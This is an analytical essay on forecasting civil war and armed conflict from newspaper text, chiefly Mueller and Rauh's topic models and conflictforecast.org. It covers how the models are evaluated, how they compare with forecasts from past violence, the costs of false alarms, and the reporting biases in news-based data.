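- Chadefaux's keywords, counted in the three newspapers, together with a democracy score and the years since the last conflict.

A sixth model had only the fixed effects, so it forecast conflict where conflict had started before. The table gives the AUC of each model.

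| Model | Civil war, overall | Civil war, within | Armed conflict, overall | Armed conflict, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Economic and political variables | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Event data | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Keywords | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Shocks and institutions | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Rainfall (Africa only) | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
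| Fixed effects alone | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Several of these models have good overall scores, but fixed effects alone, with no information about current events, reach 0.81 for civil war, which matches or beats four of the five published models. Without its fixed effects, this model gives every country the same risk in a given year, so its within score is close to guessing. Most of the other models also have within scores much lower than their overall scores. For news topics, the drop is only 0.05 for civil war and 0.04 for armed conflict. The within score of the event data for armed conflict is not far below that of the topics.

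At a false positive rate of 20%, the topic model predicted about 80% of civil war onsets. When the forecast used only changes within each country over time, just around 10% of its warnings were correct. The overall forecast, which also used differences between countries, was at times twice as precise, often because it flagged countries with repeated conflicts. Mueller and Rauh warn policymakers that even with the best model, four out of five warnings will be false.

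The within forecast had its clearest advantage over the overall forecast in countries with no earlier onset in the data. For these countries, it scored 0.83 against 0.76 for civil war and 0.70 against 0.61 for armed conflict. In the armed conflict forecasts for 2011, the within forecast ranked Syria 7th and Libya 38th, while the overall forecast ranked them 51st and 108th. A watchlist of the top 20 countries in the within forecast would have included Syria but not Libya.

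The within list also gave little warning of the civil war that started in Chad in 2006. Chad ranked 58th on that list for the year but first on the overall list. Anyone who wants to anticipate both new conflicts and relapses needs both lists.

### Peaceful news as a warning

Most of the topics that help predict when conflict starts are peaceful ones, and they help because newspapers write less about them before a conflict. When Mueller and Rauh forecast without the conflict topics, the within score was 0.79 for civil war and about 0.7 for armed conflict. With only the conflict topics, it was 0.69 and 0.67. The comparison is slightly unfair because there were twelve peaceful topics in the final year and only three conflict topics, but it shows that the model did more than detect reports of fighting.

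The justice topic, whose most common words include "court", "case", "police", "prison" and "arrest", was the only variable selected in all six runs of a *LASSO* by Mueller and Rauh, always with a negative weight. A LASSO is a kind of regression that penalises extra variables and so keeps only the most useful. Mueller and Rauh used it to choose from the 15 topics and about 30 variables from other models, at three levels of strictness for each of two kinds of conflict.

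On average, justice makes up about 7% of a country's news coverage. That share falls by about one percentage point in the year before an armed conflict and rises again after the conflict ends, reaching its highest levels in countries where the peace lasts. The LASSO results imply that a one-point fall goes with an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point in the risk of armed conflict the next year. This increase is small but not negligible, because armed conflicts start in only a few countries each year.

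The justice share might fall simply because newspapers write more about fighting, since the shares of all topics add up to 100%. Mueller and Rauh checked for this by holding all the other topic shares constant, and the justice share still fell. They connect the result with research suggesting that courts and other checks on power help to prevent violence, but they call it a correlation. Foreign correspondents might also lose interest in ordinary trials when a country becomes tense, even if its courts work as well as before. A forecaster can use the signal whichever explanation is right, provided that reporters' habits stay the same, but someone who wants to prevent a war needs to know which one it is.

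In both cases, a list of alarming words would miss the warning, because the warning is that routine news has become scarcer.

### How much of the score is really timing?

Some permanent differences between countries still affect the within forecast, even though it leaves out the fixed effect. The forecast uses the level of each topic share rather than its departure from that country's norm, so a country whose coverage is always full of violence gets a high score every year. Lebanon was among the top five for armed conflict in all three within lists that Mueller and Rauh published (2001, 2006 and 2011), and no onset followed in any of those years.

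Their two-year forecasts suggest the same thing. Compared with forecasts one year ahead, the within score barely changed, going from 0.82 to 0.81 for civil war and from 0.73 to 0.70 for armed conflict. They say the overall score stayed level because a forecast that never changes does equally well one year and two years ahead. This may also partly explain why the within score barely changed. A stricter test would subtract each country's average topic shares before ranking the cases.

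However, coverage also changes within countries. In regressions that compare each country with its own average, the share of coverage on one conflict topic rose by 3.5 percentage points in the year before a civil war, from a typical level of about 6%. These regressions describe past data rather than forecast new conflicts, but they make it unlikely that the within score comes only from permanent differences between countries. News probably does help predict timing, though probably less well than an AUC of 0.82 suggests.

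Many civil wars grow out of smaller conflicts, which also makes their timing easier to predict. A model that knew only whether a country already had an armed conflict got a within score of 0.81 for civil war, almost the same as the topics. Combining the two raised the score to 0.90 and roughly doubled the precision, from about 10% to 20%, so the newspapers added useful information beyond whether there was already fighting. For armed conflict, Mueller and Rauh cannot rule out that some violence had begun before the yearly total reached 25 deaths, in which case the conflict topics would partly reflect fighting already under way.

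Few conflicts start in any given year. In the three years for which Mueller and Rauh list onsets, there were one to four civil war onsets a year and two to five armed conflict onsets. The only civil war onset in 2001 was in Rwanda, which was 4th on the overall list and 19th on the within list. Its rank alone determined that year's AUC, which was 0.98 for the overall forecast and 0.86 for the within forecast. The within forecast's AUC for armed conflict ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across years. Pooling nearly two decades of forecasts makes the results more stable, but a difference of a few hundredths between models is still weak evidence that one is better.

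The topics' lead over rival models comes partly from how Mueller and Rauh rebuilt those models. Their keyword model combined keyword counts with a democracy score and the years since the last conflict. When they used the counts alone, the within score for civil war rose from 0.45 to 0.72, which cut the topics' lead from 0.37 to 0.10. For armed conflict, the counts alone scored only 0.53. This was still not a full test of Chadefaux's index, which he built from weekly counts in a far larger archive.

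By contrast, removing the political and economic variables lowered the event model's within score for armed conflict from 0.68 to 0.55. This was the only rival model that came close to the topics, and much of its success seems to have come from those variables. The event data also covered about half as many country-years as the topics.

The results do not depend heavily on using 15 topics. With five topics, the within scores were 0.81 for civil war and 0.72 for armed conflict. With 70, they dropped to 0.77 and 0.62, probably because such narrow topics fitted particular past wars too closely. Adding the economic and political variables to the 15 topics lowered the within scores to 0.78 and 0.69.

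Two of the three newspapers are American, the third is British, and all three write more about rich, populous and democratic countries. Mueller and Rauh guarded against some of the resulting bias by also forecasting refugee numbers, which do not come mainly from news reports. Three newspapers were too few for monthly forecasts, so Mueller and Rauh averaged the news over each calendar year, and a warning meant only that a conflict might start within the next twelve months. They later made monthly forecasts using more than 4 million articles.

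They also replaced the fixed effect as a measure of past violence, because in any given year's forecast it is the same whether a country's last war ended one year ago or twenty. The appendix already contains a sign that this matters. Mueller and Rauh tested a model without fixed effects that used only the number of years since the last conflict. It scored 0.84 for civil war, below the 0.91 that topics achieved in the same test. For armed conflict, the count of years and the 15 newspaper topics each scored 0.81, and using both raised the score to 0.84.

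## Does news add anything to the record of past violence?

After their 2018 study, Mueller and Rauh tested news against an up-to-date record of deaths, which is harder to improve on than fixed effects. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (circulated in 2021, published in 2022) compares models that used only news, only past violence, or both, for more than 190 countries. News added almost nothing where there had been recent violence. In countries that had been at peace for ten years, the record of violence was nearly useless, and almost all of the predictive power came from news.

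### Why past violence predicts so well

Mueller and Rauh counted an onset whenever a month with at least one death from organised violence followed a month with none. This definition has a much lower threshold than UCDP's 25 battle deaths in a year, and it includes terrorist attacks and killings of civilians. They found 2,112 onsets between 1989 and 2020, almost 90% of which came within two years of the country's previous violence. The chance that violence would resume in the next month was close to 40% just after a conflict, about 0.5% after two years of peace, and 0.2% after ten.

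A forecaster can therefore do well by counting the months since past violence. The history model used only three numbers: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. Its AUC for forecasts one month ahead was 0.92. The news model, which used 30 topics from more than 4 million articles, scored 0.84. A model combining the two also scored 0.92.

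Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, explain this by the way violence feeds on itself. An attack provokes retaliation, and repression provokes more protest. Armed groups also need time to resupply and replace their wounded, so fighting tends to come in bursts of two to five months and then fade. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) adds that past violence may predict well partly because many causes of conflict are hard to measure month by month or district by district, and recent deaths serve as a stand-in for them. A model based on past violence could then forecast well without showing why people are fighting.

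### How a random forest combines the two

All three models are *random forests*. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts country-months by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in the last 24 months. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that best separates onsets from peace. It measures how mixed a group is by the *Gini impurity*, which for two outcomes is

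*G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of onsets in the group. The impurity is zero if the group contains only onsets or only peace.

Take an invented set of 1,000 country-months with 40 onsets, which has an impurity of 0.077. The table compares two possible first questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Average impurity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deaths in the last 24 months? | 36 onsets in 200 months | 4 onsets in 800 months | 0.067 |
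| High share of conflict news? | 16 onsets in 200 months | 24 onsets in 800 months | 0.076 |

The tree splits on deaths first, because that split reduces impurity more. In the 800 months without recent deaths, however, news may be the better split. Perhaps three of the four remaining onsets fall in the 100 months with the most conflict news. The tree then assigns those months a risk of 3% and the other 700 a risk of about 0.1%.

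A single tree fits chance patterns in past data too closely, so a forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the cases, and averages their predictions. Mueller and Rauh's combined model used 400 trees, each up to eight questions deep. The number of months since the last death appeared mostly near the top of the trees, while many topics appeared almost only further down.

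This structure matters most in peaceful countries. A logistic regression normally gives each variable the same weight in every country, whether or not the country has had a recent war. For countries with ten years of peace, Mueller and Rauh's regression scored 0.74 with news alone but 0.64 when they added past violence. The random forest scored 0.79 with or without past violence.

News from a single month can be erratic, especially for small countries, so the models also use a running average called a *stock*. In the version that Mueller and colleagues describe for conflictforecast.org, the stock of a topic is

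stock = Σ 0.8^*a* · *w*(*a*) · *x*(*a*) / Σ 0.8^*a* · *w*(*a*)

Here *a* is how many months ago the news appeared, *w* is the amount of text about the country in that month, and *x* is the topic's share of it. Each month counts 80% as much as the one after it, so news loses half its weight in about three months. Suppose conflict made up 5% of 10,000 words last month and 20% of 30,000 words this month. Ignoring earlier months, the stock is (400 + 6,000)/(8,000 + 30,000), or about 17%. If this month had only 1,000 words, at the same 20% share, the stock would be 600/9,000, or about 7%. One alarming article in a month with little news therefore has little effect. Mueller and Rauh call the choice of 0.8 arbitrary.

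### After ten years of peace

Mueller and Rauh define hard cases as countries with no deaths for ten years, which is stricter than the 60 months used in some other studies. The table shows each model's AUC for all cases and for hard cases.

| What the model forecasts | News | History | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death next month, all cases | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Any death next month, hard cases | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
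| Any death in the next year, all cases | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Any death in the next year, hard cases | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| A month with 50 or more deaths, all cases | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A month with 50 or more deaths, hard cases | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

For hard cases one month ahead, history alone is barely better than guessing, and news accounts for all of the combined score. Hard onsets are few, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, but the interval for news (0.72 to 0.86) does not overlap with the one for history (0.44 to 0.63). For forecasts a year ahead the intervals do overlap, and the advantage of news is less certain. News alone was already more accurate than history alone for onsets more than 30 months after the previous violence.

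The last two rows show that news adds less when the outcome is serious violence. A hard case in these rows has had no month with 50 deaths for ten years, but it may have had smaller attacks. Mueller and Rauh also gave the history model the current number of deaths, since small-scale violence often precedes large-scale violence. That model scored 0.83 without news. Adding news raised the score to 0.86, a difference well within the margin of error.

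As in the 2018 study, some of the useful signals were topics that received less coverage. Terrorism took up almost twice as much of the coverage in the month before a hard onset as in peaceful months, while trade, transport and international relations took up less. Part of the 0.79 score may again reflect lasting differences between countries rather than timing. Forecasts based only on slow-moving data, such as infant mortality and type of government, scored 0.69 on a similar set of hard cases, so a forecaster can rank peaceful countries fairly well without current news.

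Mueller and Rauh also tested whether commodity prices could replace news as a predictor. Economists have studied price shocks as a cause of civil war, and the World Bank updates the prices every month. Mueller and Rauh combined the prices of 60 commodities with each country's exports, so that a fall in the price of copper would mainly affect the values for countries that export it. Used alone, prices scored 0.72 for all cases, compared with 0.90 for history on the same country-months. For hard cases they scored 0.66, compared with 0.77 for news. A model with prices, news and history together scored 0.88 for all cases and 0.77 for hard ones, so adding prices brought no visible gain.

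This does not refute the research on causes. A fall in export prices could be a real cause of war and still predict it poorly, if it made war somewhat more likely in dozens of countries at once while nearly all of them stayed at peace.

### The forecasts on conflictforecast.org

The public system works much like the 2022 model but uses more text and fewer topics. Mueller and colleagues downloaded over 6 million documents published since 1989 and used about 5.1 million of them, after removing duplicates and articles with too little text. About 70% come from BBC Monitoring, which translates local media from around the world into English. The rest come from the Associated Press, the New York Times, the Economist and LatinNews, which specialises in Latin America. A topic model reduces the text to 15 topics.

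Every month, the researchers re-estimate the topics and retrain the forest on cases whose outcome is already known, which for a twelve-month forecast means cases at least a year old. The website then publishes two forecasts, one based on news and population size and another that adds data on past violence. These data include deaths per head over the past six months, one year, five years and ten years, and the time since the last violence.

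Mueller and colleagues tested the system on the period from January 2010 to August 2023. They define armed conflict as at least 0.5 deaths per million people in a month, which is 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. When predicting all onsets in the next twelve months, the combined model caught more than half with precision above 80%, while the news model did much worse. Out of 100 onsets, the combined model could catch 50 with about 12 false alarms.

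That precision is very high for this field, partly because of how onset is defined. A country counts as at risk whenever its violence in the current month is below the threshold. A country with years of heavy fighting can therefore have an "onset" that is easy to predict after a single quieter month.

For hard onsets, defined here as those after more than 60 months of peace, the combined model's precision fell to about 20% when it caught 20% of them. Catching 20 onsets out of 100 would take about 100 warnings, 80 of them false. That is still several times better than picking countries at random, because the base rate is only a few per cent. The news model had higher precision than the combined model at very low recall, when it flagged only the few countries with the most alarming coverage, and a higher AUC in some two-year periods. Mueller and colleagues recommend the combined forecast for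 average accuracy and the news forecast as an extra warning for places where nobody expects trouble.

Accuracy held up through the Arab Spring and the pandemic, although the pandemic changed what newspapers wrote about. However, most of these forecasts were made after the fact. The researchers used only information from before each forecast date, but they chose some of the model's settings based on its performance in the first years of the test period. The website opened in July 2021, and a twelve-month forecast takes a year to check, so the evaluation covers only about 14 months of forecasts published in advance.

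Conflict Forecast's live system is fully automatic, and *The Project*, a page about the website, acknowledges that this leads to errors a country expert would not make. The news forecast usually appears in the first week of the month. The combined forecast also needs UCDP's death counts, which come out around the 20th, so the news forecast is available about two weeks earlier even when it contains no better information.

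The news forecast and the combined forecast can also disagree for months. In 2025, the news forecast for Venezuela began to rise in August, when American warships deployed off the coast, while the combined forecast jumped only in October, after people had died. A single case is weak evidence of accuracy, and this one is hard to count as a clear success because the danger came from another state and Mueller and colleagues do not aim to forecast invasions.

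### Does news help to predict escalation?

Violence is likely to continue from one month to the next in countries already at war, so Mueller and colleagues forecast whether it would escalate. They sorted average monthly deaths into four levels, with boundaries at 0.15, 0.5 and 1.5 per million people. They counted an escalation when a country's average for the next three months was at a higher level than its average for the last three. The table gives the share of cases that each model classified correctly.

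| What happened | Cases | News | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 1,345 | 82% | 71% |
| De-escalation | 1,201 | 19% | 7% |
| No change | 21,344 | 52% | 87% |

The news model correctly predicted about 1,100 escalations, roughly 150 more than the combined model. But it misclassified some 10,200 of the unchanged cases, compared with about 2,800 for the combined model, which is about 50 extra mistakes for each extra escalation. Some of these mistakes were predictions of de-escalation rather than false alarms.

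The news model makes so many mistakes because it has no data on current violence. The model estimates a level of deaths from the coverage, and the researchers compare this estimate with the actual level over the last three months. If the news from a peaceful country resembles the news from a mildly violent one, the estimate counts as a forecast of escalation.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that news contains signs of change that recent violence does not. These figures are weak evidence for that, because a model can catch more escalations by predicting escalation more often. If 40% of the combined model's non-escalation forecasts were switched at random to "escalation", it would misclassify 48% of the cases in which violence did not change, the same share as the news model. It would also catch about 83% of the escalations, so the news model, which catches 82%, does no better.

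In an earlier paper, *Using Past Violence and Current News to Predict Changes in Violence*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) reached a more modest conclusion. Their combined model relied largely on the dynamics of past violence, but news contributed meaningfully to forecasting rare outbreaks in peaceful countries.

Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that recent deaths should be the default basis for short-term forecasts, rather than a baseline for better models to beat. This is a notable position for Chadefaux, whose keyword index was among the first evidence that news could give early warning of war. The simplest model of the kind they favour, known as *autoregressive*, is

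*y*(*t*) = ρ · *y*(*t* − 1) + error

where *y* is the level of violence and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, the forecast for next month is 80% of this month's level.

Their own version was a random forest that used deaths in each of the last six months and the total for the past year. They forecast deaths one month ahead from 2018 to 2024, retraining the model every year. Deaths in the most recent month mattered most, and those from more than two months back mattered little. Adding national income, type of government, population and ethnic divisions reduced the average error by 0.2%.

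They did not test news and leave the question to future research, but they doubt that it would help much, because articles often appear after the event and reflect the world's attention rather than the violence itself. They require any new input to improve on what recent deaths already predict. That standard is sensible, and much of the evidence for news in ongoing wars has not met it. *From Newswire to Nexus*, for example, compared its language models with random draws from each conflict's past year, a much weaker baseline than a trained autoregressive model.

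The result also comes from only about 50 countries, each with at least 50 months in which people died in conflict. For a country with no such deaths, the formula above gives 0.8 × 0 = 0 for every month. Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge that such models are weakest at predicting first onsets and suggest combining them with other methods.

Even in ongoing wars, a model based on deaths can hardly predict an escalation before deaths start to rise, as *From Newswire to Nexus* points out. Chadefaux and Schincariol reply that it will at least detect the change as it begins. To do that, it needs death counts quickly. Their test used UCDP's final figures, but a real-time forecaster has only provisional ones, which arrive weeks late. News could therefore be useful during a war as an early estimate of the latest deaths, even if it contained no other signs of what was coming.

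More detailed records of violence do not make new outbreaks easy to predict either. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) used two decades of local data from Colombia and Indonesia, including violence by type and hundreds of other risk factors measured each year. Their models reliably identified the places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations a year ahead.

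### How many false alarms are worth it?

A precision of 20% may be good enough if acting on a warning is cheap and war is very expensive. Mueller and Rauh put this into a simple model. A government pays a cost *I* each time it intervenes, whether or not a conflict was coming. If one was coming, the intervention prevents it with probability *p* and saves the damage *D*. Intervening pays off when the risk of an onset is higher than

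*I* / (*p* · *D*)

They assume that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and that a conflict does $100 billion of damage. The threshold is then 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%, if one intervention in four works, and 20% if only one in twenty does. When they used their past forecasts to find the threshold with the lowest cost, they got similar answers, 4.7% and close to 20%. A government with less effective tools should therefore act on fewer warnings.

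From January 2005 to August 2020, the rule would have led to about 25 interventions a month with the more effective tools, and conflict would have been about to start in 16% of those cases. Every 100 interventions would have cost $100 billion and come before 16 onsets, preventing four of them and saving $400 billion. Random interventions would have come before an onset only 3% of the time, too rarely to cover their cost. Mueller and Rauh put the total savings over the period at $13 trillion with effective interventions and over $1 trillion with ineffective ones.

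These totals depend heavily on the assumed damage. The World Bank estimated that Syria lost $226 billion of output in the first six years of its war. The model assigns nearly half that amount to every onset, although an onset can be a single death in a country that had violence two months earlier. At $10 billion per onset, the threshold would rise to 40% for effective interventions, and ineffective ones would never pay for themselves, because each would cost $1 billion and save at most $0.5 billion on average. The formula is more useful than the trillion-dollar totals because a ministry can put in its own figures.

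The case for acting on a warning is probably strongest in countries with a long peace. In a 2019 version of the paper, Mueller and Rauh simulated what tends to follow an outbreak. An outbreak after a long peace greatly worsens a country's prospects, because the country can fall into the conflict trap, whereas a country that has only recently stopped fighting has much the same prospects whether or not violence resumes. Preventing an outbreak after a long peace may therefore avert far more than the damage of the first few months. However, the monthly risk after ten years of peace is only about 0.2%, so it would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach even the lower threshold.

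The forecasts did not always match the recorded violence. In Lesotho, the forecast risk rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no onset. In Belarus, the model gave no warning of the violence in August 2020, and the risk jumped only afterwards, when the country had a recent history of violence. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk stayed above the threshold for a long time before anyone died. The cost model counts nearly all those months as false alarms because it treats each month as a separate decision and ignores the lasting effects of an intervention. A mediator who had gone to Cameroon a year early might not have considered the warning false.

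## What do newspapers miss or distort?

Journalists write the text that news-based forecasting models use, and UCDP and similar organisations rely largely on press reports to count the deaths that researchers use to score the forecasts. Unreported riots or raids may therefore deprive a model of early signs of trouble, and researchers will count a correct warning as a false alarm if reporters miss the start of the conflict.

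### Violence that nobody reports

International news agencies have small staffs in most countries, and their reporters learn more about events near the capital than about events in remote areas. Measuring how much they miss requires a list of attacks that does not come from the news. Such lists are rare, but military forces in Afghanistan recorded almost all insurgent attacks there. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Nils Weidmann (2016) compared these records with international news reports and found that attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

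Researchers had been asking whether mobile phones lead to more insurgent violence. In the news-based data, areas with mobile coverage did have more attacks, but when Weidmann used the military records instead, the effect disappeared. If two districts each had 100 attacks, and newspapers reported 60 from the district with phones but only 30 from the one without, phones would appear to double the violence. A model trained on those reports would forecast more violence where there are phones. Later reports would seem to confirm the forecast because they would have the same reporting gap.

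Weidmann also proposed a test for this kind of bias. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news whether or not anyone nearby has a phone. If phones affect only the reporting, their apparent effect on violence should be smaller for deadly attacks than for minor ones. Weidmann found this pattern when he applied the test to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa, though researchers dispute that result.

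Attacks that do reach the news may appear in the data with the wrong location or death toll. *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compares news-based UCDP records with military records of the same 1,077 events, all deadly clashes between the Taliban and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009. The military had recorded the locations by GPS and had little reason to falsify them. In an article for the political science website Good Authority, Weidmann reports that only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 kilometres of the true one. The errors were larger in thinly populated areas and smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely see the aftermath of a bomb. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the cases, and the press did not systematically overstate or understate the number.

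A location error of 15 kilometres hardly matters in a forecast for a whole country, but it matters much more in a forecast for a grid cell about 55 kilometres across. An event recorded 15 kilometres away from its true location, in a random direction, ends up in the wrong cell about a third of the time, and half of the errors in Afghanistan were larger than 15 kilometres. Errors in the number of casualties partly cancel out over many events, but in a small conflict they can decide whether a country is recorded as reaching 25 deaths in a year.

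The true errors may be larger than these figures. Weidmann could compare only the events he could match, and the least accurate reports may have been impossible to match. Afghanistan also had far more foreign reporters in those years than most countries with an insurgency.

### One protest, many records

Software that turns articles into event data adds errors of its own. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) compared protest records in GDELT and ICEWS with two databases that relied on human coders. People compiled one of these, the Gold Standard Report, by reading local and international news from Latin America. If all the databases measured the same protests, their counts should rise and fall together, even if some recorded more than others.

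The GDELT and ICEWS databases agreed only weakly on protests in Latin America. The average correlation between them was 0.317, so each accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the other. The correlation with the Gold Standard Report was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. Agreement was better for weekly or monthly counts than for daily ones, which is reassuring for monthly forecasts. Agreement was also better for countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil, and during large waves of protest. Both databases captured the surge of protests in Venezuela in early 2014. They were least consistent about small changes in countries with little coverage, where an early warning would be most useful.

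Wang and colleagues then checked whether GDELT's protest records referred to real protests. They started with about 344,000 records with working links to articles, and had about 114,000 left after removing those that were off topic, out of date or repeated. A classifier judged just under half of these to be about actual protests, and a manual check of 1,000 records gave a similar share. Wang and colleagues conclude that only 21% of the working links led to a true protest, though their counts imply about 16% unless many records shared a link. ICEWS did better, as about 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter described protests and fewer than 20% were duplicates.

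Some researchers treat the number of repeated records of an event as a sign of its importance. That number can help a forecast, but it measures how much attention editors gave the event, and editors in London or New York may ignore a killing that matters a great deal locally. Repeated records also make counts hard to interpret, because a doubling of recorded protests could mean twice as many protests or the same protests in twice as many articles.

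These figures describe the software of about 2014. Newer systems such as POLECAT probably make fewer mistakes, but news reports would contradict each other even if the software were perfect. In *Lost in Aggregation* (2019), Cook and Weidmann cite nine reports from three news organisations about a protest in the Kyrgyz city of Osh on 21 March 2005, three days before the country's president fled. Five reports gave crowd sizes of 200, 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Three mentioned security forces who did not intervene, one described physical intervention, and one said that no security forces were there.

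A database normally has one entry for such a protest, so its compilers must reduce the five reported crowd sizes to one number. The average is 1,440, the median is 1,000 and the highest is 3,000. The choice of rule could change a forecaster's conclusion about whether crowds are growing. Cook and Weidmann reviewed eleven databases of protest and violence and found that nine combined several sources, but none explained in detail how it resolved disagreements. They recommend publishing the data from each report separately, so that researchers can compare different rules and treat wide disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

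Topic models avoid some of these problems because they do not count protests or estimate crowd sizes. But they still depend on what journalists are able and willing to write.

### When the news goes quiet

Censorship could harm forecasts more than a shortage of reporters does, because governments often tighten it when they feel threatened. The news then becomes less informative just as the risk of conflict rises. Reporters can also lose access to an area when fighting starts. Phone and internet links to the Ethiopian region of Tigray went down as war began there in November 2020, and for weeks little independent information came out.

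A complete blackout would affect a topic model differently from quiet self-censorship. The running average of topic shares on conflictforecast.org gives no weight to a month without articles, so it doesn't change during a blackout. If a country's conflict share was 17% before the blackout, it would stay at 17% until articles appeared again.

Mueller and colleagues also give the model a running total of the amount of text about each country, which falls to about half after three months without coverage. The random forest could learn that such a drop signals danger, but only if its training data included similar cases. Coverage also drops when a country is calm and foreign editors lose interest.

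Self-censorship may be more misleading than the closure of newspapers, because the papers keep publishing. If editors replace reports of unrest with sport and official visits, topic shares shift in the direction usually associated with peace. Much of the text on conflictforecast.org is translated from local media, some of it under government control. Government-controlled media can still provide useful signals, for example when official language about a minority or a neighbouring country becomes more hostile. A fall in reports about courts could also result from censorship, and it would still help the forecast if censorship usually tightened before violence.

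Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that censorship biases the news, but reply that Mueller and Rauh's 2022 study found no obvious failure in the model's predictions of hard onsets. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that news models cannot work at all without a free press, but it leaves open how much accuracy they lose. Hard onsets are rare, and those in heavily censored countries are rarer still, so even a large loss could be difficult to detect. The model's failure to predict the violence in Belarus, where the state tightly controls the media, may be an example of such a loss, though a single miss is weak evidence.

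Governments can also affect the death counts. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg use a mathematical model to ask why a government would admit to killing civilians when doing so can reduce its support. In their model, the government decides what to disclose knowing that non-governmental organisations may investigate. If real governments behave this way, the number of recorded killings depends partly on whether anyone is likely to investigate. A government that expelled human rights groups could then appear more peaceful in the data without becoming less violent, and a forecasting model that had predicted violence there would look wrong.

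### A collection of news that keeps changing

Forecasters train their models on decades of articles, but the supply of news changes over that time. In a 2016 draft of their first study, Mueller and Rauh noted that the New York Times's coverage of foreign affairs fluctuated more than that of the Washington Post or the Economist. Both American newspapers also published fewer articles about the countries in the study after the financial crisis, perhaps because they turned to domestic news. Total coverage was otherwise fairly stable, which suggests that space is limited and a war in one country may reduce coverage of another where nothing has changed.

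Adding sources to an event database improves coverage, but it makes it hard to tell whether a sudden rise in recorded events reflects more events or more newspapers. Wang and colleagues point out that GDELT has expanded its sources, including non-Western ones, without being fully open about how. ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years, but Mueller and Rauh mention in their appendix that it changed its coding software around 2012. The effects of that change can also be mistaken for a change in events unless researchers run the old articles through the new software.

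Mueller and Rauh deal with such problems mainly by using topic shares, which do not change if the number of articles doubles and the mix of subjects stays the same. The shares were also fairly steady on average. When the global financial crisis broke out, the economics topic's share rose by only about two percentage points across all countries.

This answer works for changes in the volume of news, but not for changes in the kind of news available. If a forecaster adds a news agency that specialises in security, the share of news about conflict will rise for every country the agency covers. The answer also applies better to the 2018 model than to the public forecasts, which include the amount of text as a separate predictor. This predictor gives the public forecasts more information, but also makes them sensitive to changes in coverage that have nothing to do with risk.

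The public forecasts get most of their articles from BBC Monitoring, which concentrates on Asia and Africa. Mueller and colleagues added LatinNews to compensate, but it supplied only about 39,000 articles. If BBC Monitoring closed an office or its editors translated different newspapers, the topics for a whole region could shift. Its translations are valuable, though, because the amount of English-language coverage can differ 224-fold between countries, even within a group of 22.

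The pandemic suddenly changed what newspapers covered, but the public forecasts stayed accurate. One likely reason is that the change affected nearly every country at once. AUC depends on how a model ranks cases, and the ranking of countries changes little if all of them have more health news and less of everything else. Updating the topics every month probably helped too. The result is good evidence that the system can handle a worldwide change of subject. It is much weaker evidence that the system can handle a change in one country, such as the closure of its last independent newspaper, because only that country's place in the ranking would move.

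Access to articles is another source of change. The public forecasts draw on Factiva, a commercial archive, so they depend on subscriptions and licences. GDELT became the subject of a legal dispute over its use of source material. According to Wang and colleagues, scholars then abandoned the project and found it hard to publish work based on its data. More recently, many publishers have put articles behind paywalls and blocked automated collection, partly in response to AI companies. This may have little effect on projects with a licence, but projects that collect articles from the open web could lose the newspapers that invest most in reporting and keep government media and sites that copy other people's stories. The quality of their articles might then drop even if the number barely fell.

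Funding is also a problem. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a European Commission workshop held in Brussels in March 2025. Participants described funding cuts and discontinued programmes as serious challenges and called for public access to important data sources. Policymakers who answered a survey for the workshop named limited access to data and tools as one barrier to using AI. When a source disappears, forecasters lose its future articles, and a model trained on that source may not work well with a replacement.

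### Are the models predicting violence or coverage?

The evidence that news helps predict conflict may be circular, and this is the most serious objection to it. If news reports supply both the predictors and most of the death counts, a model can score well by predicting which places journalists will cover.

Suppose that fighting in a remote province kills 30 people every year. Reporters usually learn of only 20 of these deaths, which is below the threshold of 25 for an armed conflict, so the country counts as peaceful. Before an election, foreign correspondents arrive and write about the country's tensions. The following year, reporters learn of 28 deaths, and the data show the onset of an armed conflict. A warning from a news model would then count as correct, although the violence had not changed. If the correspondents had not come, the same warning would have counted as a false alarm.

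UCDP usually consults sources besides news media, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The risk is greatest for outcomes that depend on very few deaths. In Mueller and Rauh's 2022 study, one recorded death could end ten years of peace, so the outcome could depend on a single article. Some of those ten-year periods may have included killings that nobody reported.

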